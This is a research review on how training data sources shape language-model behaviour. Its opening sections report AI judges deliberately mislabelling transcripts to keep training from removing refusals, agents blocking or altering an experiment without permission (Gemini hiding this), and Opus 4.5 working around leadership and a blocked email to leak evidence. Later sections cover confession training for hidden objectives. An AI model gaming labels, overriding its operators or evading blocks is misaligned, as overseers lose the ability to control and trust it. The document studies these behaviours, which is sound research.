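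Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases, and Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4%. When the prompt said that "compliant" transcripts would be the negative examples instead, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts hadn't changed, so the stated use of the labels caused most of the errors. In some of the judges' published reasoning, the stated goal is to keep training from removing the refusals.

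A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then often refused to give either label. With an explicit option to decline, Mythos Preview's rate was 4.4%, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time. Models from other developers made far fewer errors in the original setup, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important.

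This failure matters because developers use models to filter and rewrite training text. A rewriting model with strong preferences about how the student model should behave may act on them instead of following its instructions. Developers could check for this by giving the same transcripts to judges from several model families and varying the prompt's description of how the labels will be used.

In other simulations, Claude models acted on ethical objections without permission. In one scenario, an agent was asked to help with an experiment that might remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment in 13 of 20 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 11, though both told the team what they had done. Opus 4.7 intervened in only 2 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 and, unlike any of the Claude models, hid what it had done, in 11 of those runs.

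In another scenario, Opus 4.5 was an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that a safety result the company was about to publish was misleading. It reported the problem to colleagues and then to the company's leaders, who said they were confident in the result. After the company went ahead with the release, Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The model then gave a hesitant employee the evidence, kept reminding her of the stakes, and helped her write a post for researchers at other companies. It also warned her about the risk to her job and told her she didn't have to act.

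When a user wanted help hiding fraud, Claude models altered the company's records less often than DeepSeek V4 and Grok 4.3 did. Out of 20 runs each, Sonnet 4.6 never altered them, Opus 4.8 did so once, and Opus 4.6 did so 8 times. DeepSeek V4 altered them in every run and Grok 4.3 in 19.

Training on ethical reasoning may have contributed to both the good and the bad results, since it could make a model quicker to recognise fraud but also more willing to override people it believes are wrong. The best sampling instruction asked Claude to leave final decisions to humans, but the case studies show that later models sometimes didn't. Lynch and colleagues compared finished models with many differences in training, so we can't tell from their results what the advice data contributed. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with that data and one without, and run both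 through the new scenarios.

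## Honesty training on supplied errors and on the model's own errors

Self-correction training failed when the mistakes in its data no longer matched the student's own, and training on preference pairs made students safest when they had written both answers themselves. Honesty training is a counterexample, because GPT-4.1 learned to confess more reliably when trained on wrong answers it would never give than when trained on its own mistakes, although it also became much less accurate.

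### A false answer followed by a confession

*Self-report fine-tuning* comes from *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025). Each training example is a short conversation in which the user asks a factual question, the model answers, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model says whether it was. GPT-4.1 generated 385 high-school questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each question appears once with each answer, making 770 examples. For example, when the user asks for the term for the death of cells due to injury or disease, the model says it told the truth after answering "necrosis" and admits that it didn't after answering "apoptosis".

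Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on these conversations with SFT, and the loss covered both of the model's turns. If q is the question, a the answer, f the follow-up question and c the reply to it, the loss for one example is

−log p_θ(a | q) − log p_θ(c | q, a, f).

The first term trains the student to answer falsely half the time. The second trains it to report honestly on whichever answer it gave. Li and colleagues found that the student's accuracy on new questions of the same kind fell from 99% to 61%. When they supplied an answer and asked whether it was true, the student reported correctly 96% of the time.

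### Confessing to a hidden objective

The main test was much further from the training data. In four tasks, the student received a system prompt with a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it secret. For example, an agent booking conference travel had to favour American Airlines despite the higher prices, and a tutor had to obtain the user's email address. The tasks lasted 20 to 150 turns, and the student wrote its own turns throughout. The researchers then asked it to choose between two statements, one admitting to hidden goals and one denying them.

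They scored the answers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of admissions that were true) and recall (the share of cases with a hidden objective in which the model admitted it). Before training, GPT-4.1 always denied having hidden objectives and scored 0. After training, it scored 0.98 on average. It made almost no false admissions, so it must have admitted its hidden objective in about 96% of the cases where it had one. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

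Li and colleagues also questioned the trained student about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. The score on the same question fell to 0.90, and a decoy, an innocent cover story in the system prompt, diverted the student more easily. So the student confessed somewhat better about its own transcripts than about supplied ones, the reverse of the pattern in self-correction.

The 0.98 should not be read as a general measure of honesty, for two reasons. First, the student could read the hidden objective in its system prompt, whereas a model may be unable to describe a goal it acquired in training. Second, confessing meant disobeying the system prompt, and training may have made the student more willing to do that. In a separate test where the system prompt and the user conflicted, the student followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Li and colleagues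 traced this drop to training on the false answers. They think it contributed to the confessions but probably wasn't the main cause.

### Why the false answer has to be in the loss

Li and colleagues repeated the training without the first term of the loss, so the student read the same false answers and learned the same confessions but no longer learned to give the false answers itself. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the student no longer revealed the objective's details on any of them.

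A likely reason is that the model had almost nothing to learn from the confessions alone. Untrained GPT-4.1 already reported correctly on 98% of supplied answers when it had no reason to lie. Training on the answers alone lowered that figure to 73%. In the full method, the false answers seem to make the student report less honestly, so the confessions have some dishonesty to correct. Li and colleagues suggest that this produces larger changes to the model, which generalise further.

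In another version, they excluded the false answers from the loss but added a system prompt telling the student to answer falsely, which restored part of the transfer. Transfer may therefore require the student to represent the error as one it would make knowingly, whether because of training or an instruction.

The model's beliefs about the answers also mattered. The researchers collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one student to disown that answer and endorse the correct one, and another to disown the correct answer and endorse the wrong one, which GPT-4.1 apparently believed. The first student lost most of the transfer, while the second kept much of it. Both students trained on the same first answers, so a weaker tendency to obey system prompts can hardly explain the difference.

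### Changing only the source of the error

The damage to accuracy is serious, and training on the model's own mistakes seems an obvious way to avoid it. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested this in 2026 and reported the results on LessWrong. Tan and Li had also worked on the original method.

They sampled ten answers from GPT-4.1 to each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time, so that each had both right and wrong answers. One student trained on wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had never given in the ten samples, and another on wrong answers that it had given. The questions, the format and the wording of the confessions were the same for both students. One version of the data had 1,188 examples with multiple-choice options, and the other had 976 examples that the model answered freely. Both versions have two examples per question,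 presumably one with a right answer and one with a wrong one.

Chaurasia and colleagues call the supplied errors off-policy because GPT-4.1 wouldn't have made them before training, but the original paper calls the same kind of error on-policy because the student learns to make it during training. By this report's definitions, the errors start off-policy and become less so as training proceeds.

The first test used 100 new MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers supplied an answer, right half the time, and asked the student whether it was truthful. They subtracted the confession rate for right answers from the rate for wrong ones, so a student that confessed to everything would score zero. With no pressure to lie, both students and the untrained model did well. When a system prompt told the model to defend its answer, both students still did well, but the untrained model did not. When the prompt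 told the model to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, the student trained on supplied errors scored 48 points and the student trained on its own errors scored 5, about the same as the untrained model.

Training on the model's own errors therefore taught some resistance to pressure, but not enough to withstand the strongest prompt. With about 50 right and 50 wrong answers, each score has a margin of error of up to 20 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 43-point gap. The test may still favour the student trained on supplied errors, because that training and the test both use answers the student didn't write.

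That objection applies less to the second test, which used the tutoring tasks from the original study. The student wrote its own side of the conversation while trying to get the user's email address or send the user to a particular website. Chaurasia and colleagues plot the scores but don't state them in the text, describing the supplied-error student as close to the maximum and the others as much lower. The supplied-error student was also the only one that reliably revealed its objective when asked open-ended questions. Another student, trained on all ten sampled answers to each question, didn't match the supplied-error student.

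### The cost in factual accuracy

The researchers measured the damage on questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly before this training. The questions came from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. The student trained on supplied errors got 48% of them wrong, and the student trained on its own errors got 11% wrong. A model trained with the original method got 43% wrong.

The post gives two error rates for the untrained model, "essentially 0%" in its summary and 9% in its results. The untrained model had answered all the selected questions correctly, which would imply the 0% figure. The 9% probably comes from sampling its answers again, because a model may not get the same question right every time. If so, 9% is the fairer comparison, and training on the model's own errors added only about 2 points to the error rate.

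The 48% is close to the share of false answers in the training data, so the student seems to have learned to answer falsely at about that rate, even on questions from a different source. Li and colleagues found no significant drop on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge, provided they asked the student to reason step by step. Those tests look much less like the training examples than short factual questions do.

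Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable only for auditing. A developer could keep GPT-4.1 unchanged for ordinary work and train a separate copy to answer questions about the unchanged model's transcripts. The 0.90 score on supplied transcripts suggests that this would work fairly well, at least for objectives in the system prompt.

### Two explanations that don't account for the gap

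One possibility is that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to disown them teaches it to contradict its beliefs, which had removed most of the transfer in the experiment with very hard questions. Chaurasia and colleagues measured belief as the share of the ten samples that gave a particular answer. They made two new datasets of GPT-4.1's own errors, matched for difficulty, with average beliefs of 0.13 and 0.65. If belief were the problem, the student trained on weakly held errors should have confessed more. But the two students did about equally well at admitting hidden objectives, and both did far worse than the student trained on supplied errors.

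This makes a simple effect of belief strength less likely, but the test was small and used only one evaluation. If a wrong answer accounts for 65% of the samples, the right answer can account for at most 35%, so these questions must have been harder on average than those in the main experiment. Neither dataset included answers that the model almost never gives. Comparing 0.13 with 0.65 would therefore miss a threshold that could exist between answers the model sometimes gives and answers it firmly rejects. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of zero belief in an answer from the effect of the answer coming from an outside source.

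The other explanation is that the student trained on its own errors learned only to reject answers it might have given itself, in which case it would not reject wrong answers from elsewhere. Each student rejected 89% of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gives. Of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 does give, the student trained on its own errors rejected 47%, and the student trained on supplied errors rejected 27%.

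So the student trained on its own errors became more willing to reject such errors, but it rejected other wrong answers as often as the other student did. A narrow habit therefore can't explain why it confessed less elsewhere. The experiment leaves out the untrained model, whose answers were hard to classify, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training changed these rates. The students also seem to have been under no pressure to conceal anything, and without such pressure both had confessed reliably in the first test.

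Chaurasia and colleagues tentatively suggest that the student learns to make its reports consistent with its beliefs, and that this tendency is what transfers. This fits the earlier result with very hard questions, but it fits the comparison of weak and strong beliefs less easily, because disowning a weakly held answer should be more consistent with the model's beliefs than disowning a strongly held one.

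### Learning to lie before learning to confess

The original ablations suggest another explanation, which Chaurasia and colleagues didn't test directly. The useful part may be training the student to give answers it can recognise as false, so that the confessions have something to correct.

| Wrong answer in the training data | Does the student learn to give it? | Transfer to hidden objectives |
|---|---|---|
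| Supplied | Yes | Strong |
| Supplied | No | Mostly lost |
| Supplied, after an instruction to answer falsely | No | Partly restored |
| Student's own | Probably, but it already gives such answers | Weak |

The first three rows come from Li and colleagues and the last from Chaurasia and colleagues. Chaurasia and colleagues don't state which turns the loss was computed on in the new experiment, but the 48% error rate strongly suggests that it included the first answers. If the errors were the student's own, training on those answers would change the student little, because GPT-4.1 already got some of these questions right and others wrong. It also wouldn't teach the student to lie, because the errors would be honest mistakes.

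In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen 2.5 32B guess the gender of blog authors, then trained copies of it on its own reasoning, with either right or wrong conclusions. Both kinds of training had nearly the same effect on unrelated tests of honesty. Africa and Pfau also selected 34 persuasive wrong answers from cases where the model's activations often contained the right one. Training on these increased dishonesty on one test but not on another. This experiment was about learning dishonesty and included no confessions, but it also suggests that a model's own mistakes carry little information about lying.

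If this explanation is right, whether the student can recognise an answer as false matters more than who wrote it. The original data already suggests this, since GPT-4.1 generated both the questions and their wrong answers. Although those answers were off-policy when training began, they came from the same model that was being trained.

### How far the counterexample reaches

The results come from one closed model, GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best available, and most datasets were used for only one training run. The comparison has appeared only as a forum post. Other models might respond differently. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 without honesty training disclosed up to 40% of the details of its hidden objectives, so it had less dishonesty to correct than GPT-4.1. The researchers also couldn't check what either student represented as false, because they had no access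 to GPT-4.1's activations.

If the finding holds up, a student doesn't always learn a behaviour better when more of its training text is its own. The finding doesn't show that an outside rewriter's version of the behaviour transfers better, because the confession came from the same source in both datasets. It was a short, standard reply, with no reasoning or working method for the student to imitate. The datasets differed in the error before the confession, which was part of the context in which the student learned to confess and also text it learned to write.

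The result is compatible with the failures in self-correction, because a student that knows an answer is false only has to admit it, whereas in self-correction the student had to find and repair a mistake.

The experiment makes it less clear what a developer who edits transcripts should do with the bad step. In the broken-test example, following the original method would mean training the agent both to special-case the test and to admit it when asked. That might make the agent a good auditor, but would probably also make it cheat more often. Leaving the bad step out of the loss would avoid teaching the agent to cheat, but in Li and colleagues' experiments the same choice removed most of the transfer.

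A better test of the cause would instruct GPT-4.1 to lie, then compare training on those lies with training on falsehoods from another source and training on GPT-4.1's honest mistakes. Each dataset would need one version that includes the wrong answers in the loss and one that excludes them from it. If both kinds of falsehood worked equally well when included in the loss, and honest mistakes still failed, the benefit would come from the student learning to lie and then confess, regardless of who wrote the lie.

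## Training on states the model reaches by itself

Apart from honesty training, most of the failures so far involved a student that trained on text unlike its own and then had to work from text it had written. Developers can narrow that gap by rewriting the data to resemble the student's output, by having a teacher score what the student writes, or by supplying the start of a trajectory and training the student only on how it continues. The difficulty with all three methods is that text to which the student already assigns high probability does little damage to its other abilities but may also teach it very little.

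Nearly all the experiments below concern mathematics, other reasoning tasks or factual knowledge, so what they imply for safety behaviour is an inference.

### Rewriting solutions toward the student

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, rewrote the solutions to about 48,000 mathematics problems separately for each student, in three steps:

1. The student attempts each problem ten times without help. If any attempts reach the right answer, one of them, picked at random, replaces the expert's solution.
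2. If all ten fail, the student reads the expert's solution and makes ten more attempts, under an instruction to use it as guidance and solve the problem "in your own way". Again, one right attempt goes into the training set.
3. If those attempts fail too, the expert's solution stays.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first step supplied 60% of the solutions and the second 24%, which left 16% in the expert's words. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shares were 56%, 34% and 10%.

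The procedure closed much more of the gap on easy problems than on hard ones. When Qwen could solve a problem unaided, the average log-probability of a solution was −184 for the expert's version and −83 for Qwen's own. When it needed the expert's help, rewriting raised the average only from −281 to −259. These are totals for whole solutions, so length affects them, but the student's text evidently stayed close to the expert's on the hard problems, where it had the most to learn. The second step also reintroduces the problem of hindsight, because the student has already read the solution.

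### Weighting tokens by the student's own probability

*Importance weighting* estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. If a source q wrote the solution y, the weight on y is π_θ(y)/q(y), which is large for solutions that the student would write more often than the source does. With exact weights, the average SFT update is

E_{y∼q}[(π_θ(y)/q(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)] = Σ_{y∈S} ∇π_θ(y) = ∇π_θ(S),

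where S is the set of solutions that the source could write. Training then makes the student more likely to write something in S, without pushing it toward the source's favourite wording. If S contained everything the student might write, π_θ(S) would always equal 1 and the update would average zero, as it did for unfiltered samples.

Zhao and colleagues used a simpler weight for each token:

L(θ) = −Σ w_t log π_θ(y_t | s_t), where w_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_mix(y_t | s_t).

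Here π_mix is the distribution behind the rewritten dataset, and training treats w_t as a constant. Because π_mix is hard to compute, the method sets the denominator to 1, following an earlier method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The weight is then the student's own probability for the token. It no longer truly corrects for who wrote the text, and the states still come from the dataset.

The weight reduces how much the student learns from unfamiliar decisions as well as from unfamiliar text. Ordinary SFT pushes up a token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. With the weight, the push is p(1 − p). In the earlier broken-test example, the decision to report the test had a probability of about 5% and each style token about 22%. Ordinary SFT pushes the decision slightly harder than each style token (0.95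 against 0.78), but with the weight, the decision gets a weaker push than each style token (0.05 against 0.17).

In mathematics, the method worked well. The table shows average accuracy over five tests.

| Training text and loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| Expert solutions, ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 11.4% |
| Rewritten solutions, ordinary SFT | 30.3% | 19.1% |
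| Expert solutions, weighted | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| Rewritten solutions, weighted | 42.0% | 24.1% |

Weighting alone helped more than rewriting alone. With weighting, replacing only the problems that Qwen solved unaided gave 38.8%, and replacing only those it solved with guidance gave 38.4%, so both steps contributed to the 42.0%. Some of the gain from weighting may come from making the model more confident. The tests sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a more confident model makes fewer random errors at that setting.

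Zhao and colleagues tested the students only on mathematics, the skill they were trained on. Much of the improvement may come from making existing ability more reliable, because the student could already solve most of the problems at least once in ten attempts.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, kept a real denominator. Their training text came from a known model, π_β, so they could compute its probabilities. In one version of their method, the weight on token t is

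G_t = γ^(T−t) × Π_{j>t} [π_θ(y_j | s_j) / π_β(y_j | s_j)],

where γ is a discount of at most 1. A token counts for less if the student would be unlikely to write what follows it. The product can shrink very fast. If the student gives each later token 90% of the source's probability, the weight is 0.12 with 20 tokens to go and less than one in a billion with 200, so the researchers limit how far it can fall. They judged the method by what happened after a further stage of reinforcement learning. In the best case on logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 38.3% with the weights and 13.1% with ordinary SFT.

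### Training the rewriter itself

When a model rewrites a solution, it has the expert's version in front of it. The result may be likely in that context but still unlikely for a student that sees only the question. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a rewriter to reduce this second gap. It consists of the student's original weights plus a small set of LoRA matrices, which they trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

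r = c × (1 + λ₁ × likelihood + λ₂ × diversity).

The check c is 1 if the rewrite has the right final answer and a judge model rates its reasoning as sound, and 0 otherwise. The likelihood score compares the rewrite with other valid rewrites of the same solution. It rises with the rewrite's relative average log-probability per token under the original student, given only the question. The diversity score is higher when a rewrite differs in meaning from the others. After this training, the rewriter rewrote each of 50,000 new solutions once, and the researchers kept the expert's text wherever the rewrite failed the check.

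They then fine-tuned the original student with ordinary SFT. "General" in the table is the average score on tests outside mathematics.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B: maths | Llama 3.2 3B: general | Mistral 7B: maths | Mistral 7B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| Expert solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| Rewrites from a fixed prompt | 19.8 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
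| *Mind the Gap* rewrites | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the student | 19.8 | 43.2 | 13.6 | 36.3 |
| Trained rewriter | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |

With the trained rewriter, students kept most of the gain in mathematics, or slightly exceeded it, and lost much less ability elsewhere. Removing the likelihood score from the reward lowered the Llama student's general score to 39.4, so that part of the reward seems to matter. The trained rewriter also passed the check more often than the fixed prompt did (for Llama, 75% compared with 66%), so its dataset contained less of the expert's text.

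Training the rewriter took about 38 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for fine-tuning the student, but developers can reuse the rewriter. The rewriter trained on mathematics also rewrote medical questions well. The Llama student trained on this rewritten data scored 63.9% on a medical test, compared with 64.8% when trained on the original answers, and its general score was 43.2 rather than 35.6.

For safety text, checking the rewrites would be the difficult part. Rewarding a rewriter for likely text encourages it to remove whatever the student model assigns low probability, which may include the correction. In mathematics, a check can detect this because the answer is wrong, but it might miss a softened warning.

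### A teacher that scores the student's text

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the whole trajectory and the teacher writes nothing. The teacher only computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. The loss is

L(θ) = E_{y∼π_θ} Σ_t [log π_θ(y_t | s_t) − log π_T(y_t | s_t)],

where π_T is the teacher. This is the *reverse* KL divergence, D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_T), because the average runs over the student's text. Training on samples of the teacher's text minimises the forward version, D_KL(π_T ‖ π_θ).

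In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and overlooks that they melt. The largest penalties fall on tokens that begin a mistaken line of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it is predictable from the preceding text. A reward based only on the final answer couldn't identify where the reasoning went wrong.

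The company, which sells access to a model-training service, first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on another model's solutions to 400,000 prompts. The trained model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. By extrapolating a trend, the company estimated that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach the same score.

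The large first stage of SFT was included because reverse KL is good at choosing among things the student already does, but much worse at introducing new ones. If the student almost never samples a token, the teacher almost never scores it. Penalising the student's usual choice frees some probability, but in this form of training most of it goes to the alternatives that were already next most likely. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, by Jin, Min and colleagues, reports that reverse KL also makes the student's text less varied and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain.

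A stronger teacher doesn't always train a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers of broadly similar ability. The student learned more from the teacher whose most likely next tokens initially overlapped more with its own. With the other teacher, the overlap caught up later in training, but the student's accuracy stayed lower.

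A familiar teacher wasn't enough either. Larger teachers from the student's own training pipeline scored higher but helped only a little. Versions of the same teachers given extra reinforcement learning helped much more. The researchers conclude that a teacher has to offer something the student hasn't already learned.

One experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had improved through reinforcement learning. When it was trained with its own earlier version as the teacher, its score fell almost exactly to the earlier level. It fell just as far with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The student wrote all the training text in both runs, so training on its own states evidently doesn't protect an ability that the teacher's way of working lacks.

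### The same model with a demonstration in view

An outside teacher may have a different way of working from the student, but the student can also be its own teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave one copy of a model a question x and an expert's demonstration c, and asked it for a response of its own. The student copy saw only the question and wrote an answer, which the teacher copy scored. The loss is

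L(θ) = D_KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)).

This is close to context distillation, except that the student writes the text and each question has its own demonstration.

On a task that required choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42% right without demonstrations and 100% with them. The model shown a demonstration, which served as the teacher, was about half as far from the original model (0.68 nats) as a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations (1.26 nats). A student trained on text the teacher had written did better than one trained with ordinary SFT, but worse than one trained on text it wrote itself. The advantage of training on the student's own text therefore came partly from the states the student reached, and not just from the teacher.

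Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model facts it could not have known, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. After SFT on questions and answers, the model scored 80% both on direct questions and on questions that used the facts indirectly. After self-distillation, it scored 89% and 98%. In another experiment, they trained a reasoning model on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its reasoning, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the reasoning length. Across three separate skills, self-distillation caused no significant loss of earlier abilities.

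The researchers got their best results with forward KL, which avoids the apparent difficulty of learning new facts with reverse KL. At each position in its own text, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so a place name can gain probability even if the student has never sampled it.

Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from an example in its context. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while a 7-billion-parameter model did better by 4 points and a 14-billion-parameter model by 7. Self-distillation also took about four times as long to run as SFT.

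### One student, several sources of states

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, argues that where the states come from can matter as much as the form of the training signal. To test this, Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K in several ways and measured forgetting with TruthfulQA and MMLU. A harsh SFT run used five passes over the data and a high learning rate to deliberately produce a damaged model. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the start of a solution, the teacher wrote a short continuation, and the student trained on that continuation, much as in DAgger.

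| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Distillation from the mild SFT model | 51.2% | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| Distillation from the harsh SFT model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The student beat its damaged teacher on all three tests. Nie's explanation is that the teacher still gave useful local guidance, and the student avoided the bad states the teacher would have reached by itself.

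A simpler explanation is that the student probably started from the undamaged base model and may have moved less far from it because its training was gentler. To rule this out, Nie would have needed a student trained equally hard on complete solutions by the damaged model. His measure of how far each model's text had drifted was almost identical for the damaged teacher and its student. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation, but the measure compares only surface features of the words.

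Mild SFT matched or beat every other method on mathematics and caused almost no forgetting, although all its states came from a dataset. When the teacher only graded the student's next token instead of writing a continuation, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 4%. In this small study, the intensity of training and what the teacher supplied mattered at least as much as the source of the states.

### Supplying the start and letting the student continue

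On a very hard problem, a student may never reach a state from which it could succeed. The reinforcement learning used here compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so the student learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose the student succeeds once in 5,000 attempts. Only 0.16% of groups of eight attempts will then contain a success. If giving the student the first half of a solution raises its success rate to 20%, 83% of groups will contain one.

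Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) call their version of this idea PrefixRL in *Reuse your FLOPs*. They chose 1,000 problems that a Llama 3.1 8B reasoning model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of the way through, and gave the student the problem with the opening attached. The student wrote the rest and earned a reward for a correct answer. The loss excluded the supplied opening. They also trained the student on the original problems without openings.

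With the same total compute, the Llama student's accuracy on the training problems when given no opening was 45 points higher than with the best alternative, SFT on the correct solutions followed by reinforcement learning. On the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't trained on, its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

In separate experiments, students trained only from supplied openings, without the original problems, still improved when they had to start with no opening. Performance rose first with openings about as long as those used in training, then with shorter ones, and eventually with none. This took many more steps when the training openings were all very long. Training in supplied states therefore transferred to the students' own trajectories, unlike in the self-correction experiments with Pair-SFT.

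The students did more than memorise the openings. On one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the student used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. That share fell steadily during training, while the share using a theorem of Dirichlet instead rose from under 2%. The same shift appeared when the student wrote without a supplied opening. This part of the evidence covers only two problems and relies on keyword counts, but it shows that a student can abandon the strategy in its supplied text.

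Which model wrote the opening also mattered little. Openings from a Qwen model worked about as well for the Llama student as openings from Llama itself. Off-model SFT, by contrast, caused damage, and the difference is probably that the student here never trained to reproduce the openings. The gains in new ability carried over to other mathematics tests, but the main comparisons don't cover retention in unrelated subjects.

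### Familiar states and unfamiliar actions

Training on only the most familiar text can lead to worse results after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of SFT that counts only the tokens to which the student already gives a high probability. On logic puzzles with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this version scored highest of all the losses they compared, but after identical reinforcement learning it scored lowest, below even ordinary SFT. The model may have become more reliable at what it could already do, leaving it less to explore.

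A training example can instead combine a familiar state with an unfamiliar action. Self-distillation taught new facts this way, with the student writing the text and the teacher's probabilities supplying the missing names. The method can only teach what the teacher copy can do when shown a demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to turn a model that didn't reason step by step into one that did. For changes that large, some SFT on outside text may be unavoidable. Li and colleagues fixed failing runs of on-policy distillation by first training the student on the teacher's solutions.

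Training on the student's states doesn't separate behaviour from style, though, because a teacher's probabilities cover phrasing as well as decisions. Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' student models had no text to refer to but began answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", because the teacher copy did have one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed the habit. Developers who used a stronger model to teach a coding agent to report broken tests would also be training the agent toward that model's way of working, and would need to check that it could still code.

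PrefixRL avoids this because it doesn't train the model to reproduce anyone's wording. Developers could give the agent the first 30 steps of an old transcript, let it act from step 31, and reward an honest report. But they would need a reliable way to recognise honesty, which is harder than checking a mathematical answer. PrefixRL also took its openings from correct solutions, and the proof that training with them preserves the original goal assumes this. The agent's 30 steps might contain the mistakes that led to the cheating.

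The closest safety results are mixed. Qi and colleagues left the supplied text out of the loss when training on recovery examples, and the model's own answers still improved, but in honesty training the same choice removed most of the transfer. Fu and colleagues used on-policy self-distillation for safety, but only to teach refusals, which their models could already produce when told to.
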